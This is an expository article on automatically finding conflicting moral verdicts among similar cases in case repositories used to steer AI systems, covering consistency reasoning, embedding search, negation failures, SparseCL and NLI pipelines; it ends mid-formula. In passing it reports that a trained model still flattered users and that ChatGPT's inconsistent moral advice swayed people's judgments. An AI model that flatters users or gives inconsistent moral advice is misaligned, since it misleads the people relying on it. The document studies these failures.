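# Automatically finding conflicting moral verdicts among similar stored cases

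## Stored moral cases and what makes two verdicts conflict

A case repository is a collection of short descriptions of situations, each with a moral verdict. When a new situation comes up, people or AI systems look for a similar earlier case and follow its verdict, roughly as a court follows precedent. A verdict can be a label such as "acceptable" or "wrong", a rating, or a few sentences of text. This approach assumes that similar cases have similar verdicts. If two nearly identical cases have opposite verdicts, the guidance a user gets depends on which case the search happens to return. Automatic conflict detection uses software to find such pairs, mainly because even a modest collection contains far more pairs than anyone can read.

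### How a repository comes about

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed using such collections to steer AI systems. Stored verdicts on concrete situations would supplement general instructions, which tend to be insufficient in particular settings. The team's project page at the University of Washington gives the example of an online therapy chatbot, for which the instruction to be "harmless" provides very little guidance.

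The team tried the process on legal advice. They started from 33 seed cases, which were questions that someone might put to an AI system, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the head of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs ads asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. The experts saw seed cases next to five types of response that a chatbot might give: a warning about content policy, a refusal that sends the user to a professional, general advice without facts, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They then discussed which features of a case had determined which responses they found appropriate. Feng and colleagues call these features key dimensions. For the game company, they include where the game operates, whether minors play it and what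 sort of data the company collects. Feng and colleagues count 28 dimensions in all on the project's poster.

A language model then writes variations on the seed cases along those dimensions, and members of the public supply the verdicts. Each crowd worker reads a case with five responses and rates every response from 1 to 5 on three questions: how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same thing. (So the public here judges the AI system's reply rather than the conduct of the person in the story. For the search for conflicts this makes little difference.)

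Conflicts can easily enter such a collection. The variations are designed to be similar, and the team assigns cases to workers at random, so people with quite different values may rate two cases that differ in a single detail. The process does not include comparing verdicts on similar cases. The team acknowledges on its University of Washington page that people's preferences are sometimes irreconcilable, and it relies on a legitimate democratic process to decide which verdicts become precedents.

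According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), nobody had yet used this approach to train or align a language model. Looking up cases when making a decision is the more direct use. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a human or AI decision-maker retrieves past cases, selects the applicable ones and bases the new judgment on them. If two retrieved precedents conflict, the outcome depends on which one the decision-maker selects.

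### Why like cases should get like verdicts

Legal theorists give several reasons why a later decision should respect an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* cites equality, since if two people's situations are legally indistinguishable, treating one less favourably is inconsistent. It also cites predictability, since people can plan around decisions only if they can estimate their outcomes. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, adds that treating like cases differently can raise suspicion of bias. A robber who gets twelve years where an earlier robber got ten may reasonably suspect prejudice, even if any sentence between eight and twelve years would have been fair. Marmor gives this argument limited weight, because published reasons and appeals probably guard against bias better, and a prejudiced judge can nearly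 always find some difference between two cases.

A further worry with AI systems is that users may become inconsistent in their own judgments. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-type dilemmas (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) shifted people's moral judgments more than they realized.

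The people who maintain a repository can watch for such lapses themselves only up to a point. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* reports two online experiments, with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people, in which participants spotted inconsistency in other people's judgments more readily than in their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes work by Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), whose participants judged a dilemma differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or someone else in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that the order in which scenarios appear can sway even professional philosophers. A team that writes and reviews its own verdicts over several months is susceptible to all three effects.

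### A definition, with six cases

Consider a repository of six cases about privacy within a family.

1. A mother reads her 15-year-old son's messages because there are signs that a stranger is blackmailing him. Verdict: acceptable.
2. The mother reads her son's messages out of curiosity. Verdict: wrong.
3. A guardian opens a teenage girl's diary after hints of extortion. Verdict: wrong.
4. Worried by signs that someone unknown to her son, who is 15, is blackmailing him, a mother goes through his messages. (This is case 1 in other words.) Verdict: wrong.
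5. As in case 1, but the mother has also discovered a threat to her son's life. Verdict: wrong.
6. As in case 2, but the son asked his mother to read the messages. Verdict: wrong.

Two cases with similar morally relevant features conflict when their verdicts are incompatible and no difference between the cases justifies both verdicts. Cases 1 and 4 are the clearest example because their descriptions differ only in wording.

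Calling one case "acceptable" and another "wrong" is not a logical contradiction, because the verdicts are about different cases. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar addressed this problem in "Moral Reasoning on the Ground" (2012), which describes what they call moral consistency reasoning. Paulo's *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019) restates the test, which is to imagine that the two similar cases are the same case and ask whether the two responses would then lead to actions that exclude each other. If so, the responses are practically inconsistent, whether or not they are also logically inconsistent. If cases 1 and 5 are merged this way, the mother both may and may not read the messages. "Acceptable" and "required" are consistent under this test, since she can satisfy both by reading the messages. For ratings, someone must also decide how far apart two scores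 have to be to conflict. A 2 and a 5 for appropriateness look incompatible, but a 3 and a 4 probably do not.

Campbell and Kumar's example is set in occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapses near death at a family's door. The mother concludes, very reluctantly, that they must hand him over, because the Nazis will murder the family if they discover the rescue. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's place. She finds the thought of surrendering Marius repugnant and can see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, so she changes her mind about Jan. She reaches her new verdict by comparing the two cases, and nobody in the story cites a principle.

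Paulo breaks this kind of reasoning into five steps and illustrates them with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people immediately feel that they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it means ruining a new suit, but feel no such duty towards a starving child far away. On slower reflection, they notice that the cases are similar but their responses are opposed, and perhaps identify distance as the difference. If distance does not matter intuitively, they feel the inconsistency and want to get rid of it. They can either revise the less tenable response or look for another difference, such as the fact that many other people could help the starving child. In the last step, they test that proposal with a new case. Singer imagines idle bystanders around the pond and argues that their presence does not cancel the duty to save the drowning child.

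A conflict detector has to reproduce the step where a person notices that they have responded in opposite ways to two similar cases. Confirming the conflict then requires searching for differences between the cases, using further cases as tests. Revising a verdict is a separate job. Campbell and Kumar present their psychological evidence for the model as tentative, and Paulo argues that it covers only a limited range of moral problems, but that range includes spotting opposed verdicts on similar cases. A more serious worry is that the result depends on who compares the cases. Paulo points out that the Norwegian family might have reasoned differently if they had not counted Jan, a fellow countryman, as one of their own.

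This worry also applies to the requirement that the cases be alike. No two situations are identical, if only because they happen at different times or places, so lawyers speak of sameness "in all relevant respects". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent shows how much this depends on the way a case is described. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The decision could be read as being about beverages, consumables, or anything that can injure people if someone makes it carelessly. Similarly, the diary and the phone full of messages in Case 3 are alike if both are described as "private writing", but someone who thinks of a diary as a place for thoughts meant for nobody else will see a relevant difference.

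If two cases are alike in *every* relevant respect, no relevant difference remains, so the clause about justifying differences is strictly redundant. It is still useful in practice. One can support a claim of likeness by pointing to shared features, and software can at least approximate likeness, but the absence of a justifying difference is a negative claim about everything that might matter, including facts missing from the descriptions.

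There is also a dispute about what a conflict proves. One reason Paulo gives for consistency is that at least one of two formally inconsistent moral intuitions must be false, and practical inconsistency often involves formal inconsistency. Marmor's argument limits when we can infer a mistake. A teacher who slightly exaggerates a troubled student's talents to encourage the student would become dishonest at some level of exaggeration, but nobody can say exactly where. Two panels could judge two such teachers differently without either being mistaken, because the reasons don't settle borderline cases. In a repository, the two verdicts would still support opposite decisions in the next case, so it makes sense to report the pair. The report is then evidence that the collection gives no settled guidance on the point, but not that either verdict is wrong.

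### What a conflict is not

A moral dilemma is a clash of requirements within a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The man ought to return what he owes, but he also ought not to arm a madman. Case 1 contains a dilemma too, between the son's privacy and his safety. One verdict can settle it, and as long as the neighbouring cases are decided the same way, the collection contains no conflict.

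Disagreement between judges also concerns a single case. If half of the raters find the mother's conduct in case 1 acceptable and half find it wrong, each rater may still be consistent. Nokhiz and colleagues separate disagreement from inconsistency by comparing a language model's answers only within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, so that disagreement between schools does not count against the model. This separation is harder to maintain in a repository of majority verdicts. Suppose that 52 per cent of raters find case 1 acceptable and 48 per cent find case 4 acceptable. The two cases get opposite labels although opinion on them is almost the same, so the apparent conflict between them mostly reflects disagreement among raters about each case.

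The most common source of confusion is the justified distinction, in which two similar cases rightly get different verdicts. Cases 1 and 2 share the mother, the son, the messages and the reading, but she reads for different reasons, and most people would accept that as grounds to excuse her in one and blame her in the other. Courts call this distinguishing, and the legal limit on it is also useful outside the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later court may rely on a new fact only if it supports a different outcome without implying that the earlier decision was mistaken. Case 5 does not meet this condition, because its new fact, the threat to the son's life, strengthens the reasons for reading. Anyone who accepts the verdict on case 1 therefore cannot cite the threat to defend the verdict of "wrong" in case 5.

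Case 6 has a different verdict from case 1, but the two are not obviously alike, because the mother in case 1 acts to protect her son and the mother in case 6 has his permission. Cases 2 and 6 are both judged "wrong", even though the son's request in case 6 removes the main objection to reading his messages. Since these verdicts agree, they do not conflict under the definition. Their agreement is still a sign that the judge overlooked something, and a search for opposed verdicts will never find it.

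The definition doesn't determine which of two conflicting verdicts is mistaken. Changing case 1 to "wrong" would remove every conflict among the six cases, but the consistent repository that resulted would forbid a mother to look even when her son's life is in danger. Something similar happens when language models are trained. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model by rewarding it for arguments that it rated highly. The model became more decisive, and the order of the options stopped affecting its choices, but it still flattered users and was still sensitive to reframing. They conclude that training can improve this sort of consistency without improving the moral judgment behind it.

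### From the definition to a search

Software needs something it can compute. Let s(i, j) be a similarity metric, that is, a rule that gives any two cases i and j a number for how alike they are (often by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from the texts), and let τ be a threshold. A simple operational rule is then:

> Report (i, j) if s(i, j) ≥ τ and the verdicts on i and j are incompatible.

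The rule uses the score in place of moral similarity, which the score may measure well or badly, and it ignores any difference between the cases that might justify different verdicts. It therefore returns a list of candidate pairs that need a closer check.

The method can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a pair that it reports as a conflict although a relevant difference justifies the two verdicts. Cases 1 and 2 are likely to cause a false alarm because they share nearly all their content. A *missed conflict* is a real conflict that the method does not report. If a diary is relevantly like a phone, cases 1 and 3 conflict, but the method may well miss this because they share few words. One describes a mother, a son, messages and blackmail, and the other a guardian, a girl, a diary and extortion.

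Raising the threshold τ generally removes false alarms but misses more conflicts, and sometimes it misses conflicts without removing any false alarms. Suppose cases 1 and 2, a false alarm, score 0.9, and cases 1 and 3, a real conflict, score 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 reports both pairs, 0.8 reports only the false alarm, and 0.95 reports neither. No value of τ reports only the conflict, because the metric scores the false alarm higher.

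Such a crude rule is worth using because a large collection has too many pairs for a person to read. Each of n cases pairs with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The six cases above make 15. Feng and colleagues' 33 seed cases make 528, which one person could read. A thousand cases make 499,500 pairs, which at one minute each would take over 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Ten thousand cases make almost 50 million. Considering only pairs with opposite verdicts reduces the number, but not by enough. With two labels, and k cases that carry the first, there are k(n − k) such pairs. That leaves 5 of the 15 pairs in the small example, but 250,000 in an evenly split collection of a thousand.

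Tools therefore work in two stages. They use a fast similarity score to select candidates from all the pairs, and then a language model or a person checks those candidates more slowly and carefully. If the first stage keeps only the ten nearest neighbours of each of a thousand cases, at most 10,000 pairs remain, about 2 per cent of the total. The careful check can reject false alarms such as cases 1 and 2, but it will miss any conflict between the mother and guardian cases if the first stage never selected that pair.

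## Finding similar cases by distance between embeddings

The usual way to select candidate pairs is to turn every case description into an embedding and look for embeddings that are close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) defines an embedding model as one that converts a word, sentence or passage into a fixed-length list of numbers, positioned so that texts with similar meanings are near each other. A case of thirty words and a case of three hundred both become a list of, say, 1,024 numbers, so a computer can compare them in a tiny fraction of a second.

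### How a text becomes an embedding

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. A neural network then adjusts each token's list according to the tokens around it, so "charge" gets different numbers in "a criminal charge" and "a battery charge". Finally, the software merges the lists into one, often by averaging them.

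Training determines which texts end up close together. Developers typically show the model an anchor text, a second text they have chosen as a match, and others that don't match, then adjust the network until the matching texts are closer to each other than to the rest. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* points out that a model trained to bring paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two use such different words. For a case repository, two cases should count as a match when they have similar morally relevant features. General-purpose models don't learn this from their training pairs, though some researchers have trained embeddings on moral content instead.

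The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose three cases had embeddings of only three numbers each: u = (2, 1, 2), v = (2, 2, 1) and w = (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3. Then cos(u, v) = (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees, and cos(u, w) = (4 − 2 + 2)/9 = 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees, so u is much more similar to v than to w. Doubling every number in v would not change cos(u, v), because the cosine depends only on the directions of the embeddings.

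### The search step by step

With embeddings in hand, the search for candidate pairs is short.

1. Embed each case once and store the result.
2. For each case, retrieve the k other cases with the highest cosine similarity (its k nearest neighbours).
3. Drop every neighbour whose similarity is below the threshold τ.
4. Keep the pairs whose verdicts are incompatible, and merge pairs that turned up twice.

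The second and third steps compensate for each other's weaknesses. Every case has k nearest neighbours, even if nothing else in the repository resembles it, so the threshold removes neighbours that are too distant. A threshold alone could return thousands of pairs from a large group of similar cases, so the search is also limited to k neighbours per case.

No similarity threshold τ suits all models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared model scores with human ratings of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated very dissimilar, most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 would exclude nearly all of these pairs with most models but could admit many with E5. Someone therefore has to set τ by looking at scored pairs from the repository itself.

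For each case, it is safer to search only among cases with an incompatible verdict than to find the nearest cases first and compare verdicts afterwards. Suppose a repository has twelve versions of one case, six worded one way with the verdict "acceptable" and six worded another way with the verdict "wrong". If k is 5, each version's nearest neighbours may all be the other five with the same wording, so the search misses the conflict. Restricting the search by verdict takes no extra work when verdicts are labels, but when they are free text, the system must first work out which ones are opposed.

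Speed is the main argument for embeddings. *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on retrieving contradictory texts, compares the time taken to score pairs of texts using stored embeddings and using cross-encoders, models that read both texts together. A hundred comparisons took 0.0029 seconds with embeddings and 0.88 seconds with the smaller of two cross-encoders. At those rates, comparing all 50 million pairs in a repository of 10,000 cases would take about 24 minutes with embeddings and five days with the cross-encoder. Nearest-neighbour indexes are faster still because they skip most comparisons, though they occasionally miss a neighbour.

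### Retrieval over past decisions: Case Law Grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, final version 2025) tests this kind of retrieval on real decisions. The system embeds each new item with an off-the-shelf OpenAI model and retrieves the 15 past items closest to it by cosine similarity. A person or a language model marks each one as applicable or not, and the applicable precedents determine the decision. In the comparison condition, the decision-maker gets written rules instead.

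Chen and Zhang tried this with five groups. Three were Reddit communities (r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole), where participants decided whether to keep or remove a comment, and the right answer was the moderators' decision. The other two were groups of crowd workers who had all seen toxic posts online; one group had also been targeted by such posts. They rated posts for toxicity from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from an earlier group with the same experience. In all, 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers took part.

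In four of the five groups, precedents led to significantly more accurate decisions than rules did. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for the language model, GPT-4 Turbo. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, the gains were 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for the model, and neither was significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's lenient moderation left less for precedents to clarify. The samples were small, and people judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus, the group where their gain was largest.

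The detailed results show no consistent link between accuracy and the size of the retrieval window, k, although the paper's abstract calls larger windows beneficial. Chen and Zhang tested people only at k = 15 and simulated smaller windows by deleting the precedents that would have fallen outside them. Accuracy levelled off at k = 3 or 5 in some groups and was still rising at k = 10 in r/Games. Results were erratic at k = 1 and k = 3, probably because a small change in the ranking could push out the only good precedent. A search for conflicts faces the same risk, so it would be unwise to compare each case only with its nearest neighbour.

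The system retrieves precedents for a new case but never compares the stored cases with one another, so it encounters conflicts only when the selected precedents disagree. It then adopts the most common decision, or the nearest precedent's decision if there is a tie. Chen and Zhang note that in law such a clash would call for further reasoning. A maintainer could easily log these disagreements to collect candidate pairs, but each pair would still need its own comparison, because two precedents that both resemble a new case may not closely resemble each other.

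### When one word reverses the meaning

Two descriptions with high cosine similarity have most of their content in common, but the small difference between them may decide the case. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from US federal regulations, a long sentence announcing that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Changing "may" to "may very well" barely alters the meaning and gives a similarity of 0.96 with the original, but changing it to "may not" negates the sentence and gives a higher similarity of 0.98.

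Changing a single word can have little effect on a text's embedding. Suppose a crude model gives each of a text's N words a unit vector at right angles to all the others, and adds the vectors up. Replacing one word leaves N − 1 vectors in common, so the cosine similarity between the two versions is (N − 1)/N. For a fifty-word case this is 0.98, whether the new word is a synonym of the old one or its opposite. Real models are more subtle, but length appears to be a problem for them too, and case descriptions often run to a paragraph. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with harmlessly altered ones, reports stark differences between models, and predicts that the two kinds will become harder to tell apart as sentences get longer.

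*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the way text embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words that typically surround it. Opposites tend to appear in the same surroundings. For example, in MPNet, a popular embedding model, "Global warming is real" has a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

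Cao measured how often this happens. For each pair of sentences in a standard benchmark, Cao used a program to negate the first sentence, then checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the second sentence. Among pairs that people had rated roughly similar, the negation was closer in 51.57 per cent of cases, averaged over the models. Even among pairs rated very similar, the second sentence was closer in only 77.25 per cent of cases.

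Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that tests of whether embeddings represent negation mix up meaning and wording, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias's material, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original (shared words as a fraction of all the distinct words in both texts), against about 0.06 for full restatements. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same high overlap, the two strongest of nine model configurations scored the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons. These figures are rough, since the test sets had only ten pairs of each type and one annotator, but they suggest that good models detect reversals and that ordinary differences in wording affect similarity scores much more.

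The swamping can be complete in practice. Frias also audited a working safety check meant to detect when a rewrite had changed an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity score of 0.96. The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", either of which could easily matter in a moral case.

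Searching for conflicts by embedding distance will raise false alarms over cases where a single "not" changes the correct verdict, and will miss conflicts between differently worded accounts of the same situation. Repositories built with Feng and colleagues' method are especially prone to false alarms, because a case's nearest neighbours will often be variations that differ from it in one of the key dimensions.

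Further training can make embeddings more sensitive to negation, but it also makes them worse at finding related texts. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet further on sentences and their negated and hedged versions. The similarity between "real" and "a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54. However, the general retrieval score fell from 43 to 36. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found the same trade-off when they taught four models to reject negations and swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" against "the man bit the dog"). General retrieval got 8 to 9 per cent worse in three of the models and 40 per cent worse in the fourth. They recommend the two-stage design already described, in which cosine similarity is used to gather candidates and a separate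 verifier to judge them.

Cao's remedy gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that respond most to negation, without changing the model. Weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy on a difficult negation test from 59 to 74 per cent, where guessing would score 33. One can reserve these weights for tasks where negation matters, such as re-scoring candidates that the ordinary embeddings have already found.

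### Whether to embed the verdict

An embedding can cover only the facts of a case or include its verdict as well. Embedding only the facts fits the definition of a conflict better, because the similarity score then compares just the two situations, and the verdicts can be compared separately. *Case Law Grounding* has to embed only the facts, since a new case has no verdict yet.

If the embedding includes the verdict, two cases with identical facts but opposite verdicts become less similar, although these are the pairs that the search should find. In the crude model above, two cases with the same fifty words of facts and ten-word verdicts that share no words have a similarity of 50/60, or 0.83. A search with a threshold of 0.85 would miss this conflict but give duplicates with the same verdict a perfect score. If the verdicts differ by only one word, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable",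 the similarity is 59/60, or 0.98, so including the verdicts does little harm, but it doesn't help the search either.

The one good reason to include verdict texts is that they sometimes mention a fact missing from the description, for example that the mother had warned her son beforehand. It seems better to copy such facts into the description. Descriptions are also often worded in a way that favors one side. One author writes that the mother "checked" the messages and another that she "snooped", so an embedding meant to represent only the facts also reflects some of the verdict. Rewriting all descriptions in neutral language first would reduce this problem but might lose details.

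Embedding free-text verdicts separately and treating distant ones as opposed does not work, for the reasons just given. "She was right to read them" and "She was not right to read them" will probably be close neighbours, while two differently worded approvals may lie further apart.

### SparseCL: a score for contradiction

Xu and colleagues tried to find contradictory texts from embeddings alone, using a method called SparseCL (sparse contrastive learning). In *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity*, published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, they first argue that no model can represent contradiction as closeness. Suppose developers trained a model to place contradictory texts near each other. If A and B are paraphrases of a claim and C denies it, then C contradicts both and has to lie near both. But then A and B also lie near each other, and the model treats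 two paraphrases as a contradiction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to cosine similarity being "transitive", meaning that if A is similar to C and C is similar to B, then A is similar to B.

Strictly speaking, this is false. What does hold is that the angle between A and B is at most the sum of the angles from each to C. If both similarities to C equal s, with s at least 0, it follows that

> cos(A, B) ≥ 2s² − 1

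If A and B each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to C, their similarity to each other is at least 0.92, so matching is close to transitive. If each has a similarity of 0.9 to C, the minimum falls to 0.62, so with a threshold of 0.9, A can match C and C can match B although A does not match B. At 0.7, the minimum is just below zero, and A and B may have nothing in common.

A model could therefore place contradictions at 0.7 and paraphrases near 0, at least for three texts. As the number of texts grows, the room for this disappears. Take m wordings of a claim and m wordings of its denial, all with embeddings of length 1. Let p be the average similarity between two different texts on the same side and c the average similarity across the two sides. Add up the embeddings on each side and subtract one sum from the other. The squared length of the result cannot be negative, and working it out gives

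> c ≤ p + (1 − p)/m

If the average similarity between paraphrases is 0.4, the average similarity between contradictory texts can reach 0.6 with three wordings on each side, but only 0.42 with thirty. In a large collection, then, contradictory texts cannot on average be noticeably closer than paraphrases, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion is roughly right, even though their premise is too strong.

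Their alternative rests on the idea that a contradiction changes a few aspects of a text's meaning and leaves the rest alone. If each position in an embedding stood for one aspect, the difference between two contradictory texts would be large in a few positions and almost zero elsewhere. Mathematicians call such a list sparse. The Hoyer measure scores this from 0 to 1:

> Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

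Here d is the number of positions, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, and ‖x‖₂ is its ordinary length. With d = 4, a difference of (2, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 2/2)/(2 − 1) = 1, the highest possible sparsity. A difference of (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same length but gives (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0.

This measure avoids the problem with the paraphrases. Let A be (1, 0, 0, …, 0), let C be (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and let B equal A except for a tiny number in every position from the third onwards. When d is large, A and B both score near 1 against C because their differences from C are concentrated in the first two positions. They score near 0 against each other because their difference, however small, is spread evenly across the remaining positions.

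Ordinary embeddings do not have positions with such neat meanings. In BGE, a widely used open model, the median Hoyer score on the test passages was 0.21 for contradictions, for paraphrases and for random pairs alike. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second model in which contradictions counted as matches and paraphrases as non-matches. Afterwards the medians were 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.21 for random pairs. The final score adds up both kinds of evidence:

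> F(p₁, p₂) = cos(E(p₁), E(p₂)) + α · Hoyer(Eₛ(p₁), Eₛ(p₂))

E is an ordinary embedding model, which keeps the search on topic, and Eₛ is the specially trained one. The weight α is tuned on examples with known answers, and it ranged from 0.12 to 5.44 across models and datasets. Applying the method to a new repository would require such examples too.

The team tested the score on three collections. Arguana contains arguments and counter-arguments from an online debate site, while MS MARCO and HotpotQA contain passages that answer questions. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each of these passages. Each paraphrase served as a query, and the three contradictions were the right answers. The results below are for BGE and use a ranking score from 0 to 1, which is higher when right answers appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

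| Collection | Cosine alone | Cosine and sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.595 | 0.967 |
| MS MARCO | 0.600 | 0.909 |
| Arguana | 0.658 | 0.704 |

SparseCL's improvement over plain cosine search on HotpotQA is large, but the baseline is less bad than it looks. Each query has two other paraphrases in the collection. If cosine search ranked those two first and the three contradictions directly after them, its ranking score would be 0.62. The actual score is slightly lower, at 0.595, so cosine search was probably finding the contradictions and losing points for the paraphrases above them. In a repository with labelled verdicts, a simple filter would remove those paraphrases, because they have the same verdict as the query. SparseCL is more useful where verdicts are free text.

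The synthetic contradictions may also have made the method look more accurate than it is. GPT-4 wrote both the training and test contradictions from the same prompt. One describes ice hockey as "a non-contact team sport played on grass" in which players kick a leather ball. It keeps the structure of the original sentence but reverses almost every detail, which is not how people usually disagree. A model trained on thousands of such rewrites could learn to recognize the rewriting pattern. Xu and colleagues removed the original passages so that a model could not rely on telling human from machine text, but this doesn't remove differences in style between machine-written paraphrases and contradictions.

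The gain was less than 0.05 on Arguana, whose texts were written by people. Arguana is an imperfect test in the other direction, because the counter-argument is often the text most similar to the query, so cosine search alone can often find it. When the team added two paraphrases of each argument to the collection, the score for cosine alone fell to 0.355, while the combined score was 0.679. The advantage of SparseCL seems to depend heavily on how many of the texts most similar to the query agree with it.

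Another experiment resembles maintaining a repository. The team planted contradictions in HotpotQA until they made up about 44 per cent of search results, then used SparseCL to remove them, which cut the share to 2 per cent. SparseCL can find a contradictory pair but cannot tell which text is right, so the team gave it a paraphrase known to be correct for each affected passage, which a case repository does not have.

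Moral cases also differ from these passages in a more basic way, because opposed verdicts on two separate cases do not logically contradict each other. To find conflicting verdicts, SparseCL would need training on pairs of cases with similar facts and opposed verdicts. Collecting enough real pairs would require having already found many of the repository's conflicts, and pairs written by a language model would raise the same doubts about synthetic data.

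## Detecting contradiction between the texts of verdicts

After a similarity search produces candidate pairs, the next step is to check whether their verdicts are opposed. With labels such as "acceptable" and "wrong", this takes one line of code. Free-text verdicts are harder to compare because embedding distance doesn't measure whether they are opposed. Opposed verdicts may not share any words, as with "She had every right to look" and "No parent should do this". The standard tool is natural language inference (NLI), which determines whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

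### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a label. *Entailment* means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, *contradiction* means it must be false, and *neutral* means it could be true or false. The model also gives each label a probability.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first collection big enough to train neural networks well on this task. Crowd workers read a photo's caption without seeing the photo, then wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)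 as examples. This produced 570,152 pairs. Four more people labelled about a tenth of them, and for 98 per cent of those pairs at least three of the five labels, including the original writer's, agreed.

Entailment is directional, so "there are dogs in a field" entails "there are animals outdoors", but not the reverse. Contradiction is symmetric in logic, but a trained model may score the two orders differently, so it is prudent to run each pair in both orders.

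### Why NLI comes after the similarity search

Most NLI models are cross-encoders, which take in both texts at once. The software joins the texts with a separator, and the network adjusts each word according to the words in both. It can therefore compare "acceptable" in one verdict directly with "wrong" in the other. An embedding model has to summarize each text without knowing what the other one contains. (SparseCL, which also looks for contradictions, has the same handicap.)

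*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared an embedding model with a cross-encoder on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. When the models were trained on two topics and tested on the third, the embedding model's correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower (on a scale of 100) than the cross-encoder's.

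A cross-encoder is slow because it produces no representation of each text that can be stored and reused, so it is practical only for pairs that a similarity search has already selected.

### LegalWiz, a complete pipeline

*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts to find contradictions in legal documents. A language model wrote 50 documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions in them, some within one document and some between two. The search for these contradictions has four steps.

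1. For each sentence, an embedding model finds the five most similar sentences by cosine similarity and keeps those above a threshold. The program skips sentences of fewer than ten words.
2. An NLI model labels each remaining pair. The pair goes on if the label is "contradiction", or if the model's confidence in its label is 0.7 or less.
3. The language model GPT-4o judges whether both statements can be true at once. It returns a yes or no, a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1.
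4. A formula combines the two models' answers.

The 0.7 cut-off in the second step is meant to prevent missed contradictions. The step drops only pairs it confidently labels "neutral" or "entailment", so a pair with a doubtful "neutral" label is still checked again.

The formula in the last step is

> s = (p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

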